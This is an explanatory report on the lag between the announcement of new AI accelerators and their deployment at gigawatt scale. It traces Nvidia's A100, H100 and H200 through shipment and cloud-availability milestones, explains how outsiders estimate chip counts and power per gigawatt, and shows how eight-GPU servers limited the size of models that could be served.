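# How long new AI accelerators take to go from announcement to gigawatt-scale deployment

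## What counts as announced, shipped and deployed

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers use accelerators to train large language models and then to run the finished models to answer users' requests, which is called serving or inference. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units). Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon has Trainium, and AMD sells Instinct. Every year or two these companies present a new generation with more computing power and usually more memory per chip. A new generation can change which models are practical to train or serve, but only after factories have made enough chips and data centres have switched them on, which happens months or years after the first announcement. The measured delay depends a good deal on which events one counts from and to, and companies, reporters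 and analysts choose different ones.

### From die to rack

A die is one piece of processed silicon. Customers buy a GPU as a package, which may hold several dies and their memory. TechRadar reported in 2024 that each package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds two dies, joined into a single GPU by a link of 10 terabytes a second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the dies and holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, while the model runs.

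Counting dies instead of packages can double a GPU count. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025. He was counting dies, according to *Methodology*, the documentation for a chip-sales database run by the research group Epoch AI, so the number of packages is 3 million. Product names can also cause miscounts. A "GB200" is a unit of two Blackwell GPUs and one CPU, while a "GB200 NVL72" is a whole rack with 72 GPUs. From here on, one GPU means one package.

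Manufacturers mount packages on boards and put the boards into servers. A typical server of the Hopper generation, Blackwell's predecessor, holds eight GPUs. Servers go into racks, steel cabinets a little over two metres tall. The NVL72 is a single machine that fills a whole rack. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide lists 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine trays of switches that connect all 72 GPUs to one another.

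The switches make the rack a scale-up system, a group of accelerators linked closely enough to serve one model as if they were a single machine. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours in the rack, according to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The network card that connects the same GPU to other racks carries 50 gigabytes a second (400 gigabits), one eighteenth as much. The GPUs in the rack pool about 13.4 terabytes of HBM, and a model that fits in that memory avoids the slower links between racks.

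### The milestones

A new generation normally passes these points in roughly this order.

| Milestone | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap mention | The company has named a future chip and a target year | Specification, date, whether it appears at all |
| Launch | The company has presented the full specification at an event | Whether working systems exist in any number |
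| Samples | Selected partners have early hardware to test | Whether the design needs changes |
| "Full production" | Some stage of manufacturing is under way | Which stage, and when complete systems leave the factory |
| First revenue shipment | A paying customer has received production systems | How many, and whether anyone has switched them on |
| Ramp | Deliveries are climbing towards full volume | When the customers' sites can take them |
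| General availability | Any cloud customer may rent the chip | How much capacity there is to rent |
| Customers' work running | Installed systems train or serve real models | Whether this is more than a pilot |
| First gigawatt | Systems of this generation that draw 1 GW are in operation | Who uses them, and for what |
| Majority of new sales | The generation supplies over half of the new computing capacity sold | How much older hardware is still at work |
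| Majority of installed stock | The generation supplies over half of the capacity in operation | How many of its owners can use it for the largest models |

The order of these stages is not fixed. Google tends to announce a TPU while production is ramping up, and the chip is in full production by general availability. Epoch AI estimates that meaningful output of the TPU v5e began several months before Google offered cloud customers a preview in August 2023. A lag measured from Google's announcement will therefore look shorter than one measured from an Nvidia launch, even where the engineering took just as long.

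"Full production" is the loosest of these terms. A foundry makes the dies, a packaging line joins them to the HBM, and server makers then build, test and ship trays and racks. A company can truthfully describe a product as "in production" when only the first of these stages is running. Nvidia declared full production of Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. The chips had come back from the factory by then, but partners were still validating them, as Bajarin (2026) reported from the company's briefings in *NVIDIA CES 2026*. Nvidia (2026) announced full production again on 31 May, in a release that set the first production shipments for the autumn.

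A first revenue shipment is firmer evidence because it involves a sale, but a delivered rack may still be waiting for power, cooling or a building. Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026 that the Vera Rubin rack "has shipped". Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) added that racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, and that the first production shipments had brought in nearly $20 billion. The revenue measures deliveries, and the list of clouds shows only that some racks were running. Amazon's wording is more ambiguous. It said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI notes could mean either delivered or operating.

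### Four thresholds for "enough to matter"

How much hardware is enough depends on what someone wants to know. Four thresholds cover most of the uses that people make of the word "deployed":

1. **One developer can serve its largest model.** A single AI company has enough scale-up systems running to offer its biggest model to its own customers. This may take a small part of a generation's output if the company stands first in the queue.
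2. **One gigawatt is running.** Systems of the new generation that draw 1 GW are in operation, at one site or across several. A single site of that size is a harder test and has a date of its own.
3. **Most new computing capacity sold is of the new generation.** From here on the typical buyer gets the new chip.
4. **Most of the installed stock is of the new generation.** The installed stock means all accelerators in operation, old and new. Only at this point can a developer without special access expect to find the new hardware under an ordinary service.

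For a single company's chips, the last two thresholds compare the new generation with that company's older ones. The choice of unit can change the result. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's main chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page defines the number of H100-equivalents as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100, multiplied by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPU v7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

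By Nvidia's own count, it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Hopper made up 57% of these packages. But on paper a GB200 GPU performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so Blackwell already made up roughly two thirds of the total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. The thresholds here use computing capacity wherever the evidence allows. It is an imperfect measure for serving, where memory and the links between chips can matter as much as arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can diverge from the specification.

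### What a gigawatt holds

A gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A data centre's gigawatt figure can refer to IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment draws, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data-centre hub uses a peak facility power of 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for other operators, unless there is better evidence for a given site. At those ratios, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has about 710 to 830 MW for computers.

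A gigawatt of IT power has to cover both the racks and the networking outside them. If a GB200 NVL72 rack draws 140 to 180 kW and networking adds 10%, each rack needs 154 to 198 kW. A gigawatt then supports roughly 5,000 to 6,500 racks, or 360,000 to 470,000 GPUs.

Current specifications suggest that the upper end of that power range is too high. The server maker Supermicro gives an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for its version of the rack. SemiAnalysis puts the draw at 1.87 kW per GPU, including a share of cooling, or 135 kW per rack. Higher figures seem to come from peaks and from later models. Lenovo, for example, rates the rack with the upgraded GB300 at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. Epoch AI instead multiplies the rated power of the chips by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the other IT equipment. With SemiAnalysis' rating of 1.2 kW per GPU, that gives 2.09 kW per GPU.

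| Assumption | Power per rack with networking | Racks per GW | GPUs per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–180 kW, plus 10% | 154–198 kW | 5,000–6,500 | 360,000–470,000 |
| Supermicro, 125–135 kW, plus 10–14% | 138–154 kW | 6,500–7,300 | 470,000–520,000 |
| Lenovo, GB300 at its 155 kW peak, plus 10–14% | 171–177 kW | 5,700–5,900 | 410,000–420,000 |
| Epoch AI, 1.74 times chip power | 150 kW | 6,650 | 480,000 |

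A reasonable central estimate for the GB200 is about 480,000 GPUs per gigawatt of IT power, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Operators who reserve power for peaks in demand will install fewer. If the gigawatt in a press release means facility power, the number falls to between 340,000 and 400,000. Chips with different power ratings need their own conversion.

### How outsiders count chips

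No company publishes a full count of its accelerators in operation, so outsiders work from money or from buildings.

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reports each quarter for data-centre computing. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip generations with the help of managers' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Blackwell brought in about $11 billion. At Epoch AI's range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, that comes to between 260,000 and 330,000 GPUs.

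Prices are the weak part of this estimate because large buyers negotiate and some of what they pay for a rack is for networking, which Nvidia books separately. Huang's totals gave Epoch AI a rare chance to test its model, and the agreement was good for an estimate from outside the company. The model had estimated 2.54 million Blackwell shipments up to October 2025, about 15% below the disclosed 3 million, and 4.3 million Hopper shipments, compared with a disclosed 4 million.

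AMD reports revenue from its accelerators and server CPUs as one figure, so Epoch AI must first guess the split. Google's chips are even harder to count because Google has used most of its TPUs itself. Epoch AI therefore looks at Broadcom, the chip designer that has TPUs made for Google. It estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google, adds up the likely cost of silicon, memory and packaging for each TPU, and applies a profit margin of around 60%. This gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7. One research firm had put the price at $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue.

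Estimates of chip numbers can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from data-centre evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. Epoch AI now gives 90% intervals for its estimates, and the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. It is least confident in its Amazon estimates. All of these figures are meant to count delivered chips, which may not be online.

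Estimates based on data center buildings come closer to what is running. Dense AI sites produce so much heat that they need cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate IT power. Local permits help because operators usually have to declare the number and size of any backup generators they want. For a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

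The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. Permits describe plans that may change. As of 3 December 2026, the hub covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), so a generation of accelerators could pass 1 GW in buildings that nobody has examined.

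Analysts disagree even about the biggest sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI projected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The difference is hard to trace because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

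Satellite images cannot identify the chips inside a building. Where Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases and assumes that one quarter passes between sale and deployment. Site estimates made this way therefore cannot be used as evidence that deployment takes a quarter.

### Where each lag starts and ends

The chip histories below measure lags from launch and list roadmap mentions separately. Nvidia had already shown Vera Rubin at its 2025 developer conference, so counting from that event instead of the January 2026 launch would make the lag most of a year longer. Each history gives the dates of launch, first revenue shipment, general availability and the first known customers' work, followed by the dates, where known, on which the generation crossed the four thresholds. It labels each date as coming from the company or from an outside estimate.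 The histories include claims of "full production" as statements, but never use them to mark the end of a lag.

Most chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres have no ordinary revenue shipment. The nearest equivalent is the start of volume production or of the company's own use. Some events are dated only to the quarter, so the lag is a range up to three months wide.

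## Nvidia's A100 and H100, 2020 to 2024

The two Nvidia generations before Blackwell, Ampere (the A100) and Hopper (the H100 and H200), provide the baseline for the later lags. Most buyers ran these chips in servers of eight GPUs, which limited the size of model they could serve well but fitted into data centres much like the ones they already had.

### The A100

Nvidia launched the A100 on 14 May 2020 and announced the same day that the chip was in full production and shipping worldwide (Nvidia, 2020). The lag from launch to first shipment was therefore zero, mainly because Nvidia waited until it had chips to sell before presenting the specification. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made A100 machines generally available in November, a little under six months after the launch.

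According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia’s Q3 FY21 results*, data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2020 was $1.90 billion, up 162% in a year, partly because of the ramp of Ampere products. Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia had bought in April, also contributed, bringing in about a third of that revenue. Without Mellanox, growth was about 75%.

The A100 took much longer to displace older hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on some 500 large AI systems. Nvidia's previous chip, the V100, supplied over 90% of the installed performance in this dataset between 2019 and 2021. The A100 became the most common chip only by 2023, roughly three years after its launch, when its successor was already on sale. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the date is approximate.

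### The H100 from launch to cloud

Nvidia (2022) announced the H100 on 22 March and planned to release it in the third quarter. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, a report for the hardware site AnandTech, noted on 20 September that the chip would miss that date. On the same day, Nvidia (2022) declared the H100 in full production and said partners would release the first products in October. Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, was due in early 2023, and the company declared it in full production that March, six months after the chip.

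Nvidia first shipped the H100 in its fiscal quarter from August to October 2022, four to seven months after launch, according to *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings* (2022), the transcript of its call with analysts on 16 November. The October plan suggests that the lag was closer to seven months. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro began selling H100 servers in November. By then at least one system, Henry at the Flatiron Institute, was running. It was the first with H100s on the Top500 list of supercomputers and ranked first in the world for energy efficiency.

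On the November call Nvidia promised H100s at AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle "early next year". On 21 March 2023, a year after launch, Nvidia (2023) reported that Oracle had limited availability, Azure had a private preview, AWS expected a limited preview within weeks, and Google only had plans to offer the chip. The only clouds where anyone could rent an H100 were CoreWeave and Cirrascale, both much smaller companies. The H100 became generally available at AWS in July, Azure in August and Google in September, 16 to 18 months after launch.

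Some customers got H100s well before others. By March 2023, Meta had already deployed H100 systems for its research and production teams, and Anlatan, a small company with an AI story-writing service, was using H100s at CoreWeave to build and run its models. OpenAI still depended on the A100, which it had used to train and serve ChatGPT, and was only planning to use H100s at Azure. A developer's place in the queue could therefore change its lag from announcement to deployment by half a year or more.

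### The H200

The H200 uses the same compute die as the H100 but has faster memory and more of it, with 141 GB of HBM compared with 80 GB on the standard H100. Nvidia launched it on 13 November 2023 and claimed that it served the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model nearly twice as fast as the H100 (Nvidia, 2023). Server makers could put the new boards into their existing H100 designs.

Although little had to change for the H200, Nvidia planned shipments for the second quarter of 2024, five to seven months after the announcement. Jensen Huang delivered the first DGX H200 to OpenAI in April. By November, Nvidia listed H200 machines as available at AWS, CoreWeave and Azure, while Google and Oracle were still preparing theirs. The lag from announcement to cloud availability was therefore up to 12 months, shorter than the H100's at the same large clouds.

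All the dates below come from the companies.

| Milestone | A100 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 14 May 2020 | 22 March 2022 | 13 November 2023 |
| "Full production" | Same day | 20 September 2022 | No separate date |
| First shipment | By launch | August–October 2022 (4–7 months) | April 2024 (5 months) |
| First general availability at a large cloud | November 2020 (6 months) | July 2023 (16 months) | By November 2024 (up to 12 months) |

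### The shortage of 2023

Nobody on Nvidia's November 2022 earnings call was worried about a shortage, and one analyst asked whether its data-centre business could still grow if the big American cloud companies held their spending flat. Nvidia had just taken $702 million in inventory charges, largely because Chinese data centres were buying less than it had expected. New American export controls had also stopped it from selling A100s and H100s to China.

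Customers initially bought the H100 in place of the A100, so its early success did not raise total sales. In the quarter to January 2023, the second of the H100's ramp, its revenue was already "much higher" than the A100's, Nvidia told analysts. Yet data-centre revenue fell 6% from the previous quarter, to $3.62 billion (Nvidia, 2023).

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the November call. Over the following months, AI companies, cloud providers and their investors all tried to buy H100s. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the quarter ending January 2024. It totalled $47.5 billion for the full fiscal year, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), more than three times the $15.0 billion of the year before.

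Supply grew very fast but still fell short of demand. In late 2023, analysts at UBS estimated the wait for an H100 at eight to eleven months. By February 2024, they had lowered their estimate to three or four months.

The main constraint was packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures Nvidia's chips, etches H100 compute dies on a silicon wafer and cuts them out. It then places each die beside several stacks of HBM on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose very fine wiring carries data between die and memory, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC calls this packaging process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Few products needed it before 2023, so TSMC had few CoWoS lines.

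Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of customers' demand for the process, and he expected new lines to relieve the shortage in about a year and a half. HBM was a second constraint, because SK Hynix made nearly all of the type the H100 used.

Logic wafers, which carry the compute dies, were far less scarce. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated that the world made about 2 million leading-edge wafers a year and that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs used roughly 0.5% of them. They called this a very rough figure, probably right to within a factor of ten. On their assumption of 50 GPUs per wafer, the 4 million Hopper GPUs that Nvidia shipped outside China up to October 2025 needed about 80,000 wafers, or 4% of a single year's output, spread over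 three years. TSMC could supply that many by giving Nvidia a little of the capacity that phone and laptop chips would otherwise have used, but it had no comparable reserve of packaging lines.

### Colossus and the clusters of 2024

As supply improved, companies put more of the chips into single clusters. Meta described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each in March 2024, two years after launch. In October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta was training its next models on more than 100,000 H100s.

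Elon Musk's company xAI had announced a cluster of that size a few weeks earlier. At the start of September 2024, Musk said that Colossus, with 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, was online and had taken 122 days to build, which puts the start of work in early May. In those four months xAI fitted out the site with electrical equipment, liquid cooling and a network, and installed and connected the servers.

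Much else was in place before the 122 days began. The building was a disused Electrolux appliance factory. The H100 had been shipping for a year and a half, so xAI did not have to wait for a new design to mature. It must have secured a large part of its GPU order in advance, because 100,000 was far more than any seller kept in stock. It also brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

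The 122-day figure is xAI's own, and "online" does not necessarily mean that all 100,000 GPUs could run at full load together. Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus needed about 300 MW after xAI doubled it to 200,000 GPUs, or 1.5 kW per GPU. At that rate, the original cluster needed about 150 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's power supplier, did not approve 150 MW for the site until November 2024, so in September the turbines had to cover a large part of the load.

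The first 100,000-GPU cluster was ready a little over 29 months after the H100's launch, and xAI's construction work took up the last four. The four-month build is good evidence that a determined company can quickly fill an existing building with a mature chip, but we can infer little from it about how soon a newly launched chip can reach that scale.

By March 2025 Colossus was the largest AI supercomputer known to Pilz and colleagues, with about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest in January 2019, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 V100s. Three years after Hopper's launch, the largest known Hopper site still drew less than a third of a gigawatt.

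### When Hopper passed the thresholds

Hopper passed the threshold for new sales first, with the H100 supplying most of the computing capacity that Nvidia sold in the quarter to January 2023, seven to ten months after launch. H100 revenue exceeded A100 revenue in that quarter, and each H100 had roughly three times the computing power of an A100 for about twice the price. Hopper passed this threshold early, when the installed stock had hardly changed, partly because total sales were still small.

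No one published a date for the first gigawatt of Hopper GPUs across all sites, but Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.74 for the rest of the IT equipment, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 820,000 H100s, which would have cost $20 billion to $25 billion at an assumed average price of $25,000 to $30,000 each. If H100s made up between half and all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February 2023 onwards, deliveries reached a gigawatt between September 2023 and February 2024, about 18 to 23 months after launch, and installation would have taken additional time.

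Hopper's share of the installed stock is better documented. In early 2025, almost three years after the H100's launch, Epoch AI estimated that Hopper chips supplied about 77% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI hardware. A share that high means Hopper had passed 50% well before then.

Judging by Nvidia's revenue, Hopper GPUs probably made up about half of the total capacity delivered by around January 2024, 22 months after launch. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $25.7 billion over fiscal 2022 and 2023, and $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024. The estimate assumes that half of the $47.5 billion paid for Hopper GPUs, a quarter for older GPUs, and the rest for networking and other products. It also takes into account Hopper's better performance per dollar. If Hopper's share of revenue was lower, it would have reached half of the total capacity in the spring instead.

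Pilz and colleagues found that the H100 had passed 50% of the total performance in their dataset by July 2024, about 28 months after launch and six months later than the date based on revenue. Some of that gap probably reflects the time needed to install the chips, since they counted systems in operation, whereas revenue follows deliveries. Their sample also differs because it includes other companies' chips and government supercomputers, many of which keep the same hardware for years.

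| Threshold for Hopper | Date | Months from launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new Nvidia capacity sold | Quarter to January 2023 | 7–10 | Company statement on revenue, with chip specifications |
| 1 GW delivered, all sites | September 2023–February 2024 | 18–23 | Rough estimate from revenue |
| Most of Nvidia's installed stock | January–July 2024 | 22–28 | Rough estimate from revenue; Pilz and colleagues |

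The table doesn't show when a single developer could first serve its largest model on the new chips. Developers seldom disclosed which GPUs they used to serve a model, so that date is unknown for most of them. The H100 remained in wide use after Blackwell arrived.

### What forecasters expected in 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper in the first half of 2023 for a contest on whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had earlier advised semiconductor companies. They argued that reaching that point would require, among other things, an enormous expansion of chip and power production, and they gave that expansion a 46% chance. To show why it might not happen, they listed how long a buyer would have to wait for orders of different sizes, labelling the numbers illustrative.

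| GPUs ordered | Lead time expected in 2023 | What happened by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Seconds, from GPUs already installed in a cloud | Often longer for H100s during the shortage |
| About 1,000 | Weeks to months, for a cloud company to order and install them | 8–11 months at the worst of the shortage, 3–4 by February 2024 |
| About 100,000 | Months to years, for Nvidia to obtain more capacity from TSMC | xAI announced a cluster of this size in September 2024 |
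| About 10 million | 3–5 years, for TSMC to build new factories | Nvidia shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025 |
| About 1 billion | Years, for the world to train engineers and build factories, tools and power plants | No one has tried |

The third row has held up well. They estimated that Nvidia could then make at most about 100,000 A100s a month, so an order of 100,000 would have taken a month's entire output. "Months to years" fairly described the wait large buyers faced at the time.

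They did less well on the pace of growth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been rising by about 50% a year, which they called a "blistering rate". At that rate, revenue would have grown from $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $47.5 billion around fiscal 2026, but Nvidia reached that figure in fiscal 2024. Higher prices account for part of the rise, so the number of chips grew less than revenue did.

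The row for 10 million GPUs is harder to judge. Seven million packages in about three years looks close to the forecast, but the later chips were much more powerful. The 4 million Hopper GPUs alone had the computing power of more than 12 million A100s, the chip on which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate. Nvidia also did not need to wait three to five years for new factories. At 50 GPUs per wafer, 10 million GPUs would take 200,000 wafers, only a tenth of the leading-edge output that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated. They also pointed out that Nvidia could in theory expand about a hundredfold by taking over wafers from phones and laptops.

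Their footnote to the row partly resolves the tension. They wrote that an order of 10 million GPUs would probably require a new factory, either for the GPUs or for the chips they displaced. On that reading, the whole industry needs three to five years to make up the lost output, but a buyer who can outbid everyone else gets its GPUs sooner.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew mainly on the car industry's chip shortage. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in 2020 and could not get enough chips when demand returned. They built about 11 million fewer vehicles in 2021 alone because of the shortage, which had not ended by early 2023. Delivery times for some chip-making tools had reached 24 to 30 months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that even with billions of dollars at stake, the chip industry could not catch up in less than three years.

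The worst of the H100 shortage passed in about one year because packaging lines are quicker to build than wafer factories, TSMC already had the wafer capacity, and Nvidia could pay far more for its share of a wafer than a maker of cheap car chips could. Existing capacity helps less as AI chips take a larger share of leading-edge wafers, because there is less other production left to displace. Increasing supply then depends more on new factories, which take three to five years.

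## Why eight-chip servers limited the largest models, 2023 to early 2025

By 2024 a large AI company could buy enough Hopper GPUs to train a much bigger model than it could serve well on them. Training can spread over tens of thousands of chips because no user is waiting for the output. Serving a model to many users at a useful speed depends on how much memory the chips in one scale-up system have and how fast they can read it. For nearly all Hopper GPUs, that system was an eight-chip server.

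### Reading the memory for every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It normally produces them one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPUs work through the whole model layer by layer, and they must move each layer's weights from HBM to the compute die before using them.

A single request needs only about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a die handling one request at a time would spend most of its time waiting for memory. Operators therefore run many requests in a batch. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, which reduces the reading time per request.

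Batching does not help with the KV cache. The cache holds numbers (the "keys" and "values") that the model stores for every token to avoid recomputing them. Each request has its own cache, which the GPU must read to produce that request's next token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts the cache at 516 KB per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek designed to compress it. At a context of 100,000 tokens, one request takes up 52 GB with the Llama model and 7 GB with DeepSeek-V3. If half of an H100 server's 640 GB of HBM is free for caches, it can hold six such requests with the Llama model or 45 with DeepSeek-V3.

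Memory traffic usually limits how fast a model generates new tokens, a step called decoding, even with a fairly large batch. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates minimum times for a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions on 16 H20s, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. With 64 requests and 8,192 tokens of context each, reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The H100 can do about eight times as much arithmetic as the H20 for each byte it reads, so it would spend an even larger share of the time waiting for memory. Only prefill, the processing of the user's prompt, keeps the arithmetic units busy, because the model can work on all the prompt's tokens at once. The limits below apply to decoding.

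### Why every expert has to be in memory

Most of the largest recent models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters (weights), but only 37 billion are active for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The ratio of total to active parameters is the model's sparsity, which is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

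Sparsity reduces arithmetic, but it reduces memory traffic much less when a server has many users. Baseten, a company that hosts models, explains that the GPUs must hold every expert because each request in a batch may need different ones. The GPUs also end up reading most of the experts from memory. In each of DeepSeek-V3's expert layers, a token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the eight were picked at random for each token, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 87% of the 256, and a batch of a few hundred would use nearly all of them.

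The GPUs in a scale-up system can share this work by each reading its own part of the model simultaneously. Eight H100s can read their combined 640 GB in the time one H100 takes to read its 80 GB. A system with more GPUs could therefore run a larger model at the same speed, provided the links between them are fast enough.

The router chooses experts at every layer for every token, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out, so each token's intermediate results must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back dozens of times. An H100 GPU can send 450 gigabytes a second to other GPUs in its server, but its network card can send only 50 gigabytes a second to GPUs in other servers. The simplest way to avoid the slower network is to keep all of a layer's experts in one server.

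### The pipeline and its delay

If a model is too large for one server, an operator can split it between layers, in an arrangement called a pipeline. The first server runs the first group of layers and sends its results to the second server, which runs the next group, and so on. Each token's results cross between servers only once per split, instead of twice at every layer, and an ordinary network can easily handle that.

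The drawback is that each user gets text more slowly. A request has to pass through all the servers in turn to produce one token before it can start on the next. Other requests keep the servers busy in the meantime, so the operator loses little total output.

In 2026, a commentator used this trade-off to estimate an upper bound on model size. The estimate assumes that weights fill half of the HBM and KV caches fill the other half, and it ignores the time for arithmetic and networking. The target speed is 80 tokens a second for each user, or one token every 12.5 milliseconds (ms).

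It also assumes that multi-token prediction triples the speed. A small add-on to the model predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass and keeps the ones that match its own output. If each pass yields three tokens on average, a pass can take 37.5 ms.

Let *t* be the time in which a GPU can read all of its HBM, and *N* the number of servers in the pipeline.

1. Each server reads all its weights, which fill half its memory, in *t*/2. All *N* servers together take *N* × *t*/2.
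2. Each server holds KV caches for every request in the pipeline, but only one request in *N* is at that server at any moment. The server therefore reads only 1/*N* of its cached data in each pass, which takes *t*/(2*N*). Over *N* servers this adds up to *t*/2.
3. A complete pass takes the sum of the two, (*N* + 1) × *t*/2.

A pass must fit into 37.5 ms, so *N* can be at most 75/*t* − 1, rounded down to a whole number. Weights fill half of the memory and each 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the model can have at most one parameter per byte of HBM, or *N* times the number of bytes in one server.

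| | H100 server | H200 server |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in eight GPUs | 640 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Time to read all of it (*t*) | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| 75/*t* − 1 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Servers in the pipeline (*N*) | 2 | 1 |
| Most parameters at 4 bits | 1.3 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

The reading times are based on the nominal speed of the memory stacks. Nvidia rates the H100's memory slightly lower, at 3.35 terabytes a second. At that speed, *t* is 24 ms, which still allows two servers.

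The H200 is a better chip than the H100 and seems to do worse only because of rounding. With a model of 2.3 trillion parameters, two H200 servers would need 45 ms for a pass and reach 67 tokens a second, narrowly missing the target. Even so, the H200 did not raise the bound by much. It has 76% more memory than the H100, but its memory speed rose by less than that, so reading all of its memory takes longer.

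### How the bound moves

The bound depends heavily on how fast users want their text. The next table keeps the threefold gain from multi-token prediction and varies only the target speed and the bits per weight.

| Tokens per second for each user | H100 servers | Parameters at 4 / 8 bits | H200 servers | Parameters at 4 / 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 9.0 / 4.5 trillion | 9 | 10.2 / 5.1 trillion |
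| 40 | 6 | 3.8 / 1.9 trillion | 4 | 4.5 / 2.3 trillion |
| 60 | 4 | 2.6 / 1.3 trillion | 2 | 2.3 / 1.1 trillion |
| 80 | 2 | 1.3 / 0.64 trillion | 1 | 1.1 / 0.56 trillion |
| 120 | 1 | 0.64 / 0.32 trillion | None | – |

Hopper servers could therefore run models of several trillion parameters, but only slowly. At 20 tokens a second, text still appears faster than most people read. Speed matters more for reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. Writing 50,000 tokens takes about ten minutes at 80 tokens a second and 42 minutes at 20.

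For the years up to early 2025, the 8-bit figures are probably closer to practice. Hopper GPUs have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so operators who store weights in 4 bits have to convert them before use. DeepSeek trained and served DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8 bits. At that precision, the weights alone take up 671 GB, more than an H100 server can hold.

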